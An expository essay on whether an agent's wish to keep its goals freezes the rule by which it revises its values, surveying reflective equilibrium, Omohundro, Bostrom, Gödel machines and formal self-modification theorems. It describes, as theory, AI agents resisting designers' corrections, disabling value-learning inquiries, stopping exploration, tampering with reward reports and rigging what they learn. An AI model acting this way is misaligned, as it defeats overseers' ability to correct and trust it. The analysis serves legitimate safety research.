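# Does Goal Preservation Freeze the Rule by Which an Agent Revises Its Values?

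## Values, the rule that revises them, and revision of the rule

People who reflect on their values sometimes change them, and some people also change the standards by which they make such changes. For example, a woman might revise her moral views by looking for consistency. She believes that anyone who passes a drowning child must wade in, even if it ruins a good coat. She also believes that she may keep money that would save a child abroad. She cannot find a difference between the two cases that she is willing to defend, so she gives up the second belief and starts to donate. After some years of such revisions, her views rest on a few general principles. She then sees that these principles imply she should care no more for her mother than for a stranger. Earlier she would have given up her belief that she should care more for her mother. This time she asks why consistency with a principle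 should outweigh a belief she is surer of than any principle, and she decides that consistency should count for less.

She changed what she values when she began to donate, but by giving consistency less weight she changed how she will settle future conflicts among her values.

Moral philosophers call her method reflective equilibrium, John Rawls's name for adjusting one's general principles and judgments to each other until they agree. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, many defenders of the method hold that people must work out what counts as consistency through reflection, and that nobody can specify it beforehand. The entry also considers a person who comes to accept "anti-theory", the view that ethics should be local and practical and do without systematic principles. On the usual understanding, she can never reach equilibrium, because an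 equilibrium must contain principles. The entry calls this restriction hard to justify when everything else is open to revision.

Baumberger and Brun, in *Reflective Equilibrium and Understanding*, describe the same thing in the study of any subject. An inquirer wants her theory to be coherent, simple, precise and wide in scope, and these aims conflict, so she has to weight them. Halfway through, she may find that accepting less precision would give her much simpler principles, and change the weights. Baumberger and Brun hold that the exact weights result from reflection and don't have to be fixed before it starts. *Some Uses of Reflective Equilibrium* mentions in passing Nietzsche's more dramatic version of the thought, that a person successfully trained in intellectual honesty will end up questioning its value.

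### Final goals, utility functions and self-modification

A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, while a subgoal is a means to another goal. A man who plans to take the train to Rome to see a friend will fly if there is a strike, because taking the train was only a subgoal. Bostrom's examples of possible final goals in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) include some very odd ones, such as calculating the decimals of pi forever. He points out that any intelligent agent will routinely change its subgoals as it learns more, but whether it will change its final goals is a separate question.

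A utility function assigns a number to each possible course of events, with higher numbers for those the agent prefers. When the agent is unsure what will happen, it weights each number by its probability and adds the results. An even chance of 10 or 0 is worth 5, so the agent prefers a certain 6.

Decision theory usually takes an agent's values as given. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, object that people, institutions and machines are often unsure what their values are. They extend the standard theory to cover this uncertainty, and prove that under broad conditions an agent gains expected utility by refining its values before it chooses.

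An agent self-modifies when it changes its own program, its utility function, or its policy, which specifies what it does in each situation. People do this slowly and indirectly, while software can do it by editing a file. In one experiment in *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026), coding agents worked under written statements of values such as openness or conservation. Some agents could rewrite their statement at each iteration and carry the new version forward, while a set of invariants stayed fixed. On a preliminary reading, the statements grew longer and more specific to the task. The gap between the highest and lowest average final scores was three times as wide among agents with fixed values as among agents that could edit theirs. These scores measure how well the programs performed, so they do not show whether the values themselves converged.

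When an agent modifies itself, it also changes the agent that will write its later modifications. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines the process so that the current agent writes the next change, and a different agent, the one with that change in place, writes the change after it.

### Notation

Let v(t) be an agent's value state, the values it holds at time t. Let R(t) be its update rule at that time, the procedure that produces its next values from its current ones and any new evidence e(t). Let M be whatever determines how the rule changes.

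v(t+1) = R(t)(v(t), e(t))

R(t+1) = M(v(t), R(t), e(t))

In the woman's case, v includes her view about the child abroad, and R includes the weight she gives to consistency. M is whatever in her lowered that weight in response to the clash over her mother. She probably could not write her M down. To describe her case, M must have v among its inputs, because one of her moral convictions made her think less of consistency.

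The line between v and R is one of function. A standard belongs to R when it drives revision and to v when the agent revises it, so the same standard can belong to either. Caring about consistency can therefore belong to R, though one might object that it is just one more value, which belongs in v with the rest. Baumberger and Brun face the same objection, because Catherine Elgin, whose theory they develop, treats an inquirer's aims and her views about the subject together. They grant that the two have much in common but separate them by function: the aims drive the revision, and the inquirer revises the views.

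*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) divides the state of a self-modifying AI agent in a similar way. The state includes the agent's memory, its reward interface, the range of hypotheses it can represent, an update algorithm, and a "meta-decision layer" that governs which edits to itself the agent accepts. The update algorithm corresponds roughly to R and the meta-decision layer to M.

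### Autonomous and non-autonomous change

A process is autonomous, in the mathematical sense, when its next state depends only on its present state, by a fixed law. For example, let v be the weight the woman gives to a stranger's welfare when her family's has a weight of 1. Suppose v starts at 0.2 and no new evidence comes in.

v(t+1) = v(t) + ½ × (0.6 − v(t))

0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.55, …

At each step she moves half of the remaining way to 0.6. Whenever v is 0.4 the next value is 0.5, whatever the date.

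In a non-autonomous process, the law itself varies from step to step. Here c(t) replaces the fixed fraction ½, and equals ½ at the first step, then ¼, then ⅛, and so on.

v(t+1) = v(t) + c(t) × (0.6 − v(t))

0.2, 0.4, 0.45, 0.469, …

She now goes from 0.4 to 0.45, because c has fallen to ¼ by the time she reaches 0.4. Had she started at 0.4, she would have gone to 0.5, so v alone does not determine her next value. The steps also shrink so fast that v levels off just under 0.485, well short of 0.6. From a different starting point, it would level off somewhere else.

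### Three outcomes

The rule in this example has two settings, the target of 0.6 and the fraction c. She may keep changing them indefinitely, and her values may then keep changing too. Critics of reflective equilibrium have made a similar complaint. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry cites David Copp's objection that a person can change her mind while the relevant facts stay the same, so that the standard of justification drifts.

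Or the settings may stop changing, say at 0.6 and ½, while v still moves. This is a frozen rule. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, wrote a computer model of reflection that has one. The state of their simulated agent consists of a set of commitments and a theory, which is a set of principles. The rule gives each state a score:

Z = 0.35 × account + 0.55 × systematicity + 0.10 × faithfulness

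Account is high when the theory implies the commitments and little else. Systematicity is high when much follows from few principles, and faithfulness is high when the agent has kept its initial commitments. The agent picks the theory that scores best with its present commitments, then the commitments that score best with that theory, and repeats this until neither step changes anything. In one run, it starts from five commitments, none of which implies another, and reverses one of them to fit its first theory. It then drops one of the theory's principles, because the theory gains more in simplicity than it loses in account, and later gives up the commitment that only this principle had supported. Its views change considerably, but the weights stay fixed throughout. Beisbart and colleagues prove that every run ends, because there are finitely many states and each change raises the score.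 They leave open whether the weights are part of the method, depend on the topic, or are up to the agent. The model therefore has a rule for revising commitments (R) but no rule for revising the weights (M).

The remaining possibility is that R becomes "change nothing" (c = 0 in the numerical example), which freezes the agent's values. The simulated agent's commitments have also stopped moving by the end of a run, but it still has a working rule and might well start revising again if somebody altered them. An agent with c = 0 would keep whatever commitments it had, no matter what anyone told it. *Agentic Safety* warns of AI agents that come close to this, when optimisation makes them resistant to later updates and feedback becomes "toothless".

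Values stay frozen only as long as M leaves R alone, because if M raised c again, v would start changing again. R can keep changing even after v has almost stopped, as in the example with the shrinking fraction, where c changes at every step forever.

### The pair follows a fixed law

Because the woman's standards change along the way, her moral views taken alone follow no single law. But open-ended reflection does follow a law, at least if M stays the same and no evidence arrives from outside, so freezing would not introduce one.

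The shrinking fraction shows why. Suppose that M is the instruction to halve c at every step, and count c as part of the state. The pair (v, c) then goes from (0.2, ½) to (0.4, ¼) to (0.45, ⅛), and whenever the pair is (0.4, ¼) the next one is (0.45, ⅛). The date has dropped out. The same works for any update rule. With no evidence to write in, the two equations become one:

(v, R) → (R(v), M(v, R))

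Nothing on the right-hand side refers to the time, so the pair is autonomous although v by itself is not.

Mathematicians often make this move. *Bivariate partial mapping for detecting causality in complex non-autonomous system* (2026) treats the outside factor that drives the change in the rule as an internal variable. *Stochastic dynamics learning with state-space systems* (2025) uses an even simpler method, adding a clock to the state. The clock version shows that calling a process "autonomous" implies little about it. If somebody picked the woman's values for each year by rolling dice and wrote them in a list, the process would count as autonomous with a clock in the state, because the law could be the list itself.

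Enlarged systems of this kind are often skew products, which *Nonautonomous control systems and skew product flows* (2025) defines as systems in which one part drives the other and does not depend on it. The halving of c fits this definition, since c affects v but v does not affect c. The woman's case does not fit, because her moral views changed her rule. Her case can be represented by replacing the halving with c(t+1) = v(t) × c(t). The pair then runs (0.2, 0.5), (0.4, 0.1), (0.42, 0.04). Although v and c now affect each other, the pair still follows one law.

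Both conditions matter. If evidence arrives from outside, the next pair depends on that evidence as well as on the present pair. *On the dimension of pullback attractors in recurrent neural networks* (2025) treats neural networks that receive a stream of inputs as non-autonomous for this reason, and recovers a fixed law by counting the whole input sequence as part of the system. For a person, that would mean counting every book she will ever read and every argument she will ever hear, which is formally valid but of little practical use. A frozen rule also does not by itself make v predictable, since the same rule can lead her to quite different values on different evidence.

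The condition on M is harder to assess. If M changes too, we can add it to the state and ask what changes it, and so on upwards. For a program on an ordinary computer, this ends no later than the hardware, where the contents of memory are the state and the processor's instructions are the law. If the program makes random choices, the law fixes probabilities instead of a single next state. Philosophers disagree about whether anybody could state the top level for human reflection. Kenneth Walden holds that reflective equilibrium has no fixed inputs, methods or goals, and that it is a mistake to define it positively. Schmidt (2024), in *Defining the method of reflective equilibrium*, replies that a purely negative account rules out too little. He argues that a definition should explain why someone who deduces her views from a dogma she refuses to examine is not following the method. He proposes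 four rules, which he says reflection may also revise.

"Freezing" means that R stops varying. The pair (v, R) follows the same law before and after the freeze, but afterwards M returns the same R every time. The woman would therefore settle each later conflict among her values by the standards she had when R stopped changing.

Bostrom argues that an agent with final goals is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later, which gives it an instrumental reason to prevent changes to them. He calls this goal-content integrity. Does the wish to preserve its goals also lead an agent to freeze the rule by which it revises its values? If so, do the standards it started with, some of them arbitrary, become permanent?

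## The case that a rational agent keeps its goals, and what has been proved

Bostrom's case for goal-content integrity builds on Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), which lists tendencies that Omohundro expects in any sufficiently advanced AI system, whatever its design, unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. One of these "drives" is to protect the utility function from modification. Bostrom is wary of the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological urge. He notes that people with very different aims have reason to file a tax return, but nobody would normally call that a drive.

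### The argument and Gandhi's pill

The argument applies to any system that picks the actions most likely to accomplish its goal. As Omohundro explains in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a lecture on the paper, such a system has an unusual amount at stake when it edits its own software, because a faster algorithm will improve its performance forever and a small accidental change to its goals will make it behave badly forever, by its present standards. It therefore has reason to study itself closely before it edits anything, and to work out exactly what its goals are, since its builders may have left them implicit in an algorithm. The system can foresee that its later versions will edit themselves too, and it needs to make its present goals explicit to ensure that those edits serve them.

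Omohundro expects an agent's goals to end up as a utility function. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, using up time and energy without improving its situation by its own standards. According to the expected utility theorem, an agent is open to losses of this general kind unless it acts as if it were maximising expected utility. Competition pushes an agent to fix only the weaknesses that competitors are currently exploiting, but an agent that can inspect its own program has reason to fix them all, if the repairs take few enough resources. Bostrom is less sure that agents will make these repairs. An agent with incoherent beliefs may lose money to a clever bookmaker, but the incoherence does it little harm if it never expects to meet one or refuses all bets. His own version of the argument needs only final goals, so it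 does not require them to form a utility function.

The last step is that an agent wanting to maximise a certain utility function will do worse by that function if it later maximises a different one. Omohundro's example is an agent that loves books. If a mutation or a malicious arsonist's suggestion gives it the goal of burning them, it will fail to protect books and will use all its skill to work against its original goal.

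Bostrom places the argument within a broader thesis, instrumental convergence. Certain instrumental aims would raise an agent's chances of reaching its goal across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Survival and goal-content integrity are two such aims, and he thinks the second is more fundamental for software. A program whose final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi could copy itself exactly. It would then lose little if somebody deleted the original, because the copy would carry on calculating, but it would lose a great deal if somebody changed the copy's goal.

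Arbital's *Consequentialist preferences are reflectively stable by default* sets out the best-known illustration, which comes from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Gandhi does not want people to be murdered, and somebody offers him a pill that would make him want to kill. If he knows what the pill does, he will refuse it, because he expects that he would then murder people, and he regards their deaths as bad. By the same reasoning, a machine that always takes the action it expects to lead to the most paperclips will refuse an edit that would make it stop wanting paperclips.

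A murderer who understood that a pill would make him peaceful would refuse it for the same reason as Gandhi, so the argument doesn't depend on Gandhi's goodness. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*, uses the example to make the general point that agents with many different utility functions would each choose to keep their own.

### The premises

Written out in full, the argument about the pill assumes that:

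- Gandhi chooses the option whose consequences he expects to be best.
- He knows that the pill would change what he wants.
- He expects that he would act on his new wants, and would therefore kill.
- He judges those killings by the values he has now.
- The pill has no benefit large enough to outweigh them.

He therefore refuses. According to Arbital, an agent will want stable preferences if it is a consequentialist and has "big-picture understanding", meaning that it grasps how its own code is related to what happens in the world. To actually have stable preferences, it also needs skill at self-modification, because without it the agent may not know which edits would lead to which outcomes. The assumption about benefits can also fail. Omohundro and Bostrom both list exceptions, such as when other agents can see an agent's goals and will deal only with those that have the right ones.

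The argument depends mostly on the assumption that Gandhi judges the killings by his present values. If he instead rated each future by the values he would have in it, the pill would look attractive, because the later Gandhi would want people dead and would get his wish. Better foresight would not help, because he would foresee the murders and count them as successes. Someone who defends goal preservation therefore has to say why an agent should judge by the goals it has when it chooses. The usual answer is that this is what it means to have a goal. A person who wants fewer murders does not want a future self who is content with however many there are.

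*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) notes that survival may serve one of an agent's goals without serving its final goals as a whole. The same holds for keeping a goal.

A man who wants to write a great novel and be a good father might be a better father if he stopped wanting to write. But judged by everything he wants now, giving up the novel would be a loss, and he could keep both goals and spend more time with his children. An agent that optimises perfectly never has to lose one goal to give another enough weight. The mathematical results assume such agents, each with a single utility function that already settles the trade-offs, so the gap between what serves one goal and what serves all of them does not arise.

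In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses decision theory to test the broader thesis for an agent with randomly chosen desires. He finds that instrumental rationality still creates a bias towards preserving desires, as Bostrom had conjectured. This bias is weaker than Gandhi's reason for refusing, because particular agents may still have desires that favour a change.

### Schmidhuber's Gödel machine

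Four years before Omohundro's paper, Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) described a program that follows the same principle. The program may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful.

The program starts with two parts. One acts in the world, and might be an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, which learns from rewards. The other searches for proofs. It works from axioms that describe the hardware, the program itself, whatever is known about the environment, and a utility function, typically the total reward that the machine can expect over the rest of its life. The searcher produces candidate rewrites together with attempted proofs, until it has a proof of a statement of this form:

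u(rewrite now) > u(keep the present program and go on searching)

The machine then carries out the rewrite, which may replace everything, including the proof searcher.

Schmidhuber proves that, if the machine's axioms are consistent, it will not settle for the first small improvement and miss a better one. The right-hand side of the inequality includes the value of any better rewrite that further searching would find. So if waiting were worth more than switching, the machine could not prove that switching was worth more.

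The machine may also rewrite its utility function and the statement it has to prove before a rewrite, but only if the new versions are provably better according to the old ones. Schmidhuber builds in the assumption that an agent judges changes by its present goals, so his machine illustrates what such an agent would do but is not a separate reason for judging changes that way.

Schmidhuber holds that his Gödel machine collapses R, M and any levels above them into one, because a proof that a rewrite is useful must account for every later rewrite it makes possible. A new proof searcher would be a new rule for revising the program, and the machine can install it only if the old searcher proves that doing so is useful under the old utility function. The rule can change many times in this way, as long as each version is tested by the one before it.

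The machine may even delete its revision rule. Schmidhuber imagines an environment in which the highest reward comes from repeating one pleasurable action forever, as quickly as possible. To save time, the machine might then delete most of its software, including the proof searcher, after which it could no longer revise anything. In most environments, he expects the machine to keep searching for proofs and only speed up parts of the search.

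A Gödel machine can also keep its first rule because it fails to prove that another would be better. Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and the machine has to pass over any change that it cannot prove is an improvement. Schmidhuber notes that one can construct environments and utility functions for which the machine would never find such a proof. He also describes a more permissive version, which rewrites itself as soon as it proves that the change would not make things worse.

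*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves an impossibility result for automated gates that decide whether to replace one agent with another. Such a gate might be a test suite, a reward model or a program that analyses code. The proofs construct adversarial candidates using a theorem of Stephen Kleene's, which guarantees that some programs' behaviour depends on their own description. These gates must always return a decision. The Gödel machine doesn't have to, since it can keep its present program while it searches indefinitely for a proof, but it may pass up good changes as a result.

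### Hibbard's proposition

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) designed utility functions that give an agent no reason to falsify its own observations. He then wanted to know whether the agent might edit its utility function and start to falsify them.

He represents the agent by a function π, which takes the history so far and returns both an action and the function that the agent will use next:

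π(h) = (a, π′)

If π′ is the same as π, the agent has left itself alone. The value of π after a history h is the utility of that history plus the discounted value of what follows:

v(π, h) = u(h) + γ × v(π′, ha)

Here ha is the history h followed by the action a, and the agent averages over the observations that might come next. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a unit of utility counts for 0.9 one step later and 0.81 two steps later. Hibbard's agent, π*, always picks the action and successor with the highest value. His Proposition 4 states that π* always picks itself as its successor.

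The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that after some history a different successor would do strictly better than π*. Then that successor would go on to do better than π* after at least one observation. But π* by definition chooses the best available combination of action and successor at that point, so nothing can do better.

Hibbard makes three assumptions. The first is that the environment can neither read nor alter the agent's program. The second is that the agent changes itself only for a strict improvement, not when there is a tie; he asks why it should bother otherwise. The third is that the discount factor is constant. If it varied, the agent could have a reason to change its later self. For example, it might prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow, but prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. It could then foresee that in 30 days it would take the $100, which it now considers the worse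 choice.

The proposition covers the utility function and the discount factor, but Hibbard treats the agent's beliefs differently. An agent cannot use its current model of the world to foresee that another model would predict better. It has to learn this from what has already happened, and its design already includes a procedure for doing so. Its model of the world can therefore keep changing while its utility function stays the same.

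### Hedonistic, ignorant and realistic agents

Hibbard's proof shows that at least one optimal agent does not modify itself, but it does not rule out equally optimal agents that do. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) set out to prove a result about all optimal agents, because safety calls for knowing that nothing can go wrong.

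At each step in the model, an agent chooses an action in the world and either the policy or the utility function it will have at the next step. It can make any modification at any time. This exaggerates what real agents can do, but if an agent with so much freedom declines to use it, agents with less freedom pose no extra problem. After each action, the environment produces a percept, which is what the agent observes.

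One of their examples is an agent that plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface. Its utility at each step is its reward, which depends on making legal moves and winning. The interface has a bug, and the agent discovers that it can type a command that sets its utility function to 1 whatever happens. Whether it types the command depends on how it values the future, and Everitt and colleagues distinguish three ways of doing so:

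Hedonistic: E[u(t+1) + γ × V(π)]

Ignorant: E[u(t) + γ × V(π)]

Realistic: E[u(t) + γ × V(π(t+1))]

E denotes expected value. The term u(t) is the current step's utility under the agent's present utility function, and u(t+1) is its utility under the function the agent is about to adopt. V(π) is the value of continuing with the present policy, and V(π(t+1)) is the value of continuing with the policy the agent will have after the change. A hedonistic agent rates each later step by the utility function it will have by then, while ignorant and realistic agents rate every step by their present one.

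The numbers in this example do not come from the paper. The discount factor is 0.9 and honest work yields 0.6 a step, so an agent that works honestly forever expects 0.6 + 0.54 + 0.486 + … = 0.6 / (1 − 0.9) = 6. The agent can instead adopt a utility function that always returns 1. It still works honestly during the step in which it makes the change, but afterwards it has no reason to prefer one action to another, and its actions yield only 0.1 a step by its original utility function.

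The hedonistic agent credits itself with 1 at every step, for a total of 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. The ignorant agent expects to keep working as before and rates the work by its present utility function, so its total is 0.6 + 0.9 × 6 = 6. The realistic agent foresees that it will stop working. It expects 0.1 per step from the next step on, which is worth 0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = 1, so its total is 0.6 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.5.

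| Agent | Rates later steps by | Expects to act on | Change | Keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | its later utility functions | its present policy | 10 | 6 |
| Ignorant | its present utility function | its present policy | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | its present utility function | its later policy | 1.5 | 6 |

The hedonistic agent makes the change, the ignorant one is indifferent, and the realistic one refuses. The theorems generalise these three results.

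Theorem 14 states that a hedonistic agent can do no better than to adopt at once the constant utility function that always returns 1, because no utility function in the model can return more. Everitt and colleagues add that an equivalent result holds for a hedonistic agent that correctly predicts its own later actions, so foresight alone does not protect a goal. In the worst case, the chess player ends up caring only about surviving to enjoy its perfect scores, and it could be hard to stop. It might equally well not care whether anyone switched it off.

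According to Theorem 15, an ignorant agent assigns the same value to a plan whichever modification the plan includes, as long as neither its utility function nor the available policies depend on past modifications. It may therefore modify itself or not, and it might damage its own circuitry by accident. Designers can easily build such an agent if they treat it as separate from the world it acts on and assume its actions never affect it.

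Theorem 16 is the main result. Suppose that an agent's first policy, π(1), is optimal by the realistic value function. Then at every later time, whatever the agent has observed, the policy it has by then chooses an action exactly as good as the one π(1) would have chosen, by the original utility function:

Q(h, π(t)(h)) = Q(h, π(1)(h))

Q(h, a) is the realistic value of taking action a after history h, as the first utility function measures it.

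The proof is by induction. The first policy acts optimally by assumption. Suppose the policy at time t also acts optimally. Its action includes the choice of a successor. If a successor would act worse than π(1) after even one possible percept, choosing it has a lower expected value than choosing π(1) for the next step, because the agent gives every percept a nonzero probability. An optimal policy would not make that choice, so the successor must also act optimally. The same reasoning applies to each later successor.

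Everitt and colleagues measure performance by the first utility function, which is exactly what a realistic agent maximises, so they call it "nearly tautological" that such agents perform well. The theorem adds that good performance survives any number of self-modifications, including ones that an agent makes when it is indifferent between two options. Hibbard needed his agent to leave itself unchanged when it was indifferent. With that convention even an ignorant agent would never change, as Everitt and colleagues point out, so his result depended heavily on the convention.

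The three theorems confirm that the conclusion of Omohundro's informal argument follows if an agent foresees the effects of modifying itself and judges the future by its current utility function, and that it can fail if either condition is missing. They don't show that a rational agent must judge the future by its current utility function.

### What the theorem implies about the rule

A policy in this model covers every possible history, so a learning algorithm that changes its behaviour with experience counts as a single policy that never changes. Everitt and colleagues give the example of Q-learning, a standard method for improving a program's estimates of how good each action is. A plan for revising one's standards in response to new arguments would likewise be part of a policy.

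Theorem 16 applies to R as well as to v. A realistic agent may replace its rule for revising its values if the new rule leads to actions that are just as good by the original utility function. The theorem rules out any change that would lead to worse actions, including a change to a rule that the agent might have come to prefer after long reflection. If the woman who came to give consistency less weight had been a realistic agent, she would have refused that change, provided she knew where it would lead and judged the results worse by her earlier values.

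The same pressure can also stop learning that designers wanted to keep. An agent may need to try actions that look inferior to find out whether its model of the world is wrong. Methods that force it to do so typically lower its expected utility, and Everitt and colleagues warn that a realistic agent may modify itself to stop exploring. They see a similar danger in some designs for value learning. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, expects that an agent with most kinds of values will resist any further updating of them.

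### The limits of the proof

The theorem holds only for histories that the agent actually reaches. A chess player that always opens by advancing its king's pawn may adopt a policy that plays absurdly after any other opening of its own. This makes no difference as long as it keeps to its plan, but if a hardware fault moved the wrong pawn, the theorem would guarantee nothing about its play from there. The theorem does cover every move by the opponent, because the agent receives those moves as percepts.

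The agent may still replace its code with a faster version that behaves the same, or exchange its utility function for another that leads to equally good actions. Everitt and colleagues observe that, in the standard model without self-modification, every policy is optimal for some utility function, such as one that assigns maximum utility to doing what the policy prescribes. A chess player could swap the goal of winning for the goal of making the moves that its winning policy prescribes. Its final goal would be different, but it would play the same moves. So the theorem protects how well the agent's actions serve the original goal, but it allows the written goal to change.

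The agent must also optimise perfectly, and it must know which of its actions would modify it. Everitt and colleagues mention a Mars rover that damages its computer by driving into a rock. In their model, the rover would know that driving into the rock means choosing a different policy. A real rover would have to learn this, and until it did, it would be much like an ignorant agent. They call relaxing this assumption an important next step.

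Keeping the utility function also does not guarantee that an agent will do what its designers intended. A realistic chess player has no reason to set its utility to 1, but it may still tamper with the chessboard program so that it reports false wins. The player would still have its original goal, which was to maximise the reward it receives. The theorem also does not cover changes that people make to the agent, although Everitt and colleagues expect a realistic agent to resist attempts by its designers to correct a badly specified utility function.

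Finally, neither the agent's utility function nor its beliefs may refer to its own modifications. The restriction on beliefs means that the agent cannot expect its environment to respond to a change in its goals, which excludes cases where people would treat it better or worse because of those goals. The restriction on utility functions rules out penalties for self-modification. Designers could try to prevent dangerous changes by penalising every modification, but this would also penalise useful ones, such as faster code. Everitt and colleagues show that no penalty is necessary.

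The restriction also excludes agents that care about being open to change. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), for example, defines goals that accept updates, and extends the definition to goals that favour creating other agents only if those agents' goals also accept updates. Or suppose the woman values questioning her own standards for its own sake. She compares two lives in which she does and observes exactly the same things, except that in one she keeps revising her standards and in the other she stopped years ago. She thinks the first is better, but a utility function of the kind the theorem allows must assign both lives the same utility. Her present values give her a reason to keep revising, and Theorem 16 does not apply to her.

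## How a fixed rule can leave values open to change

A doctor who wants her patient to recover will change the treatment when a blood test shows that it isn't working. Her goal stays the same, and because of it she would object if somebody withheld the results. Some researchers hope to build machines that revise their values the way she revises treatments. Such a machine would have one fixed goal, roughly to bring about whatever is valuable, and could use evidence to correct its opinions about what that is. It could then change almost everything it pursues without changing its utility function, so goal-content integrity would give it no reason to resist those changes.

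On this view, the woman who began donating to children abroad may have kept the same final goal throughout. Perhaps she had always wanted to do what was right and learned more about what that was.

### Value learning

Researchers call this kind of design "value learning". Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, compares it to teaching a computer to recognise cats. Nobody can write an exact test for whether a video contains a cat, but programmers can train a system on labelled examples. People also cannot list everything they care about, so Soares considers systems that use examples to learn which outcomes are good.

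Daniel Dewey proposed a mathematical version in 2011. His agent has a set of candidate utility functions and a rule, P, that gives the probability of each candidate after any history of actions and observations. As *Value learners & wireheading* explains, the agent rates each possible future by the utility functions that would be probable in that future, and picks the action with the highest expected rating:

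u*(h) = Σ P(u | h) × u(h)

Here h is a complete history, and the sum runs over all candidates u. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) points out that u* is itself a utility function and never changes.

*Value learners & wireheading* has the example of a drone that brings somebody a sandwich, either at home or at work. Suppose that the drone thinks the two places equally likely, and that it can phone to ask. Its fixed utility function then includes these ratings:

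- It flies to her home without phoning: ½.
- It phones, hears that she is at home, and flies there: 1.
- It phones, hears that she is at home, and flies to her workplace: 0.

Before the call the drone has no preference between the two places, and afterwards it strongly prefers one. It had all three ratings from the start, though an observer might think it had acquired a new goal. The ratings also give it a reason to phone, since it expects ½ if it guesses and 1 if it asks.

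P is the agent's update rule R, written out in advance for every history. The probabilities P assigns at a given time are the agent's value state v. New evidence changes v without changing P. Because u* is fixed, Theorem 16 applies to it, so a realistic agent with this utility function will not make itself worse at following P.

Like the hedonistic agent that gives itself perfect scores, Dewey's agent rates a future by the values it would have there. But it can't adopt whatever utility function it likes, as the hedonistic agent can, because it can only reach the probabilities that P assigns to utility functions given what it has seen and done.

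### An inquiry that one agent blocks and another protects

In this invented example, an agent has ten units of resources to spend on good A or good B. An inquiry is about to report which good matters, and it is equally likely to favour either. The agent can let the inquiry go ahead or disable it.

A naive learner values only A. Its designers have arranged that, if the inquiry favours B, it will get a new utility function that values only B. By its present values, the inquiry gives it an even chance of 10 or 0, for an expected value of 5. If it disables the inquiry, it will spend all ten units on A and get 10.

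An uncertain learner wants to spend the units on whichever good matters, and thinks it will learn from the inquiry which one that is. If it waits for the report, it will get 10 whichever good matters. Without the report, it expects 5 however it divides the units, because each unit has an even chance of going to the wrong good.

| Agent | Expects with the inquiry | Expects without it |
|---|---|---|
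| Naive learner | 5 | 10 |
| Uncertain learner | 10 | 5 |

The naive learner disables the inquiry, while the uncertain learner would give up almost five of its ten units to keep it. But after any report, both would spend their resources in the same way.

Everitt and colleagues warned that a realistic agent may stop itself from learning values, and they had designs like the naive learner's in mind. Soares imagines a system that, after its early training, highly rates a world full of cheap animatronic figures imitating happy people. It can foresee that more training data would lower this rating and that it would then build fewer figures, so it has a reason to remove the part of itself that learns. Programmers could try to lock that part of the code, but Soares doubts that anyone could trust the lock once the system could model and modify itself. Armstrong calls the problem motivated value selection.

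A condition in London and Mohseni's theorem separates the two learners. It requires an agent's present valuation of an option to equal the average of the valuations it expects to have after reflection. The uncertain learner values spending everything on A at 5 and expects to value it at 10 or 0 after the report, an average of 5. The naive learner also expects to value it at 10 or 0 later but values it at 10 now, so it violates the condition.

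London and Mohseni's result that refining one's values is beneficial depends on this condition and on the agent being unsure how reflection will turn out. It extends I. J. Good's 1967 result that free information cannot lower expected utility. In their main example, an arborist and a baker find a rare orange and quarrel over it. On reflection, the arborist realises that he mostly wants the seeds and the baker that she mostly wants the rind, so each can have the part they want. Reflection helps because an agent that can see what an option contains can choose the best part of it instead of accepting the average. But the arborist and the baker only make their existing values more precise, and neither comes to value something they had rejected. The theorem therefore gives weaker support to learning that would take an agent from A to B.

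The uncertain learner also has less reason to inquire as it becomes more confident. If it is 90% sure that A matters, it expects 9 units without the inquiry and 10 with it, so it will give up at most one unit to inquire. At 99.9%, it will give up at most a hundredth of a unit. If every inquiry requires giving up more than that, its values will stop changing, although its rule is intact and it would start inquiring again if an inquiry required giving up little enough.

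The effect of goal preservation on R therefore depends on whether the utility function includes R. The naive learner's utility function gives no weight to R, so the agent replaces R with "change nothing", which freezes its values as well as its rule. The uncertain learner's utility function is defined through R, so the agent keeps R, and its values continue to change as it gets new evidence. It would also resist designers who wanted to replace R with a better rule, unless R already treated their opinion as evidence.

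### Steering what one learns

An agent that protects its rule for learning values may still try to influence what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn a reward function while already trying to score well on it. Its running example is a child deciding between becoming a banker and a doctor. She will ask one parent and adopt whichever goal that parent recommends. The banker's goal is easier to achieve and will give her a reward of 10, while the doctor's will give her 1.

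Suppose that the parents agree, and that the child does not know what they think. She can then ask either of them and learn something that was true before she asked. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process uninfluenceable, because the right goal depends only on facts about the world:

P(goal | history) = Σ P(goal | world) × P(world | history)

The sum is over the worlds she might be in. Her actions are part of the history, so they affect how much she knows about which world she is in, but not which goal is right in that world.

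Now suppose she knows that her mother will say "banker" and her father "doctor". She can choose her goal by choosing whom to ask. This makes the process riggable, meaning that the goal she can expect to end up with depends on what she does. She will ask her mother, because she wants to maximise the reward from whatever goal she ends up with, and a banker's goal is easier to achieve.

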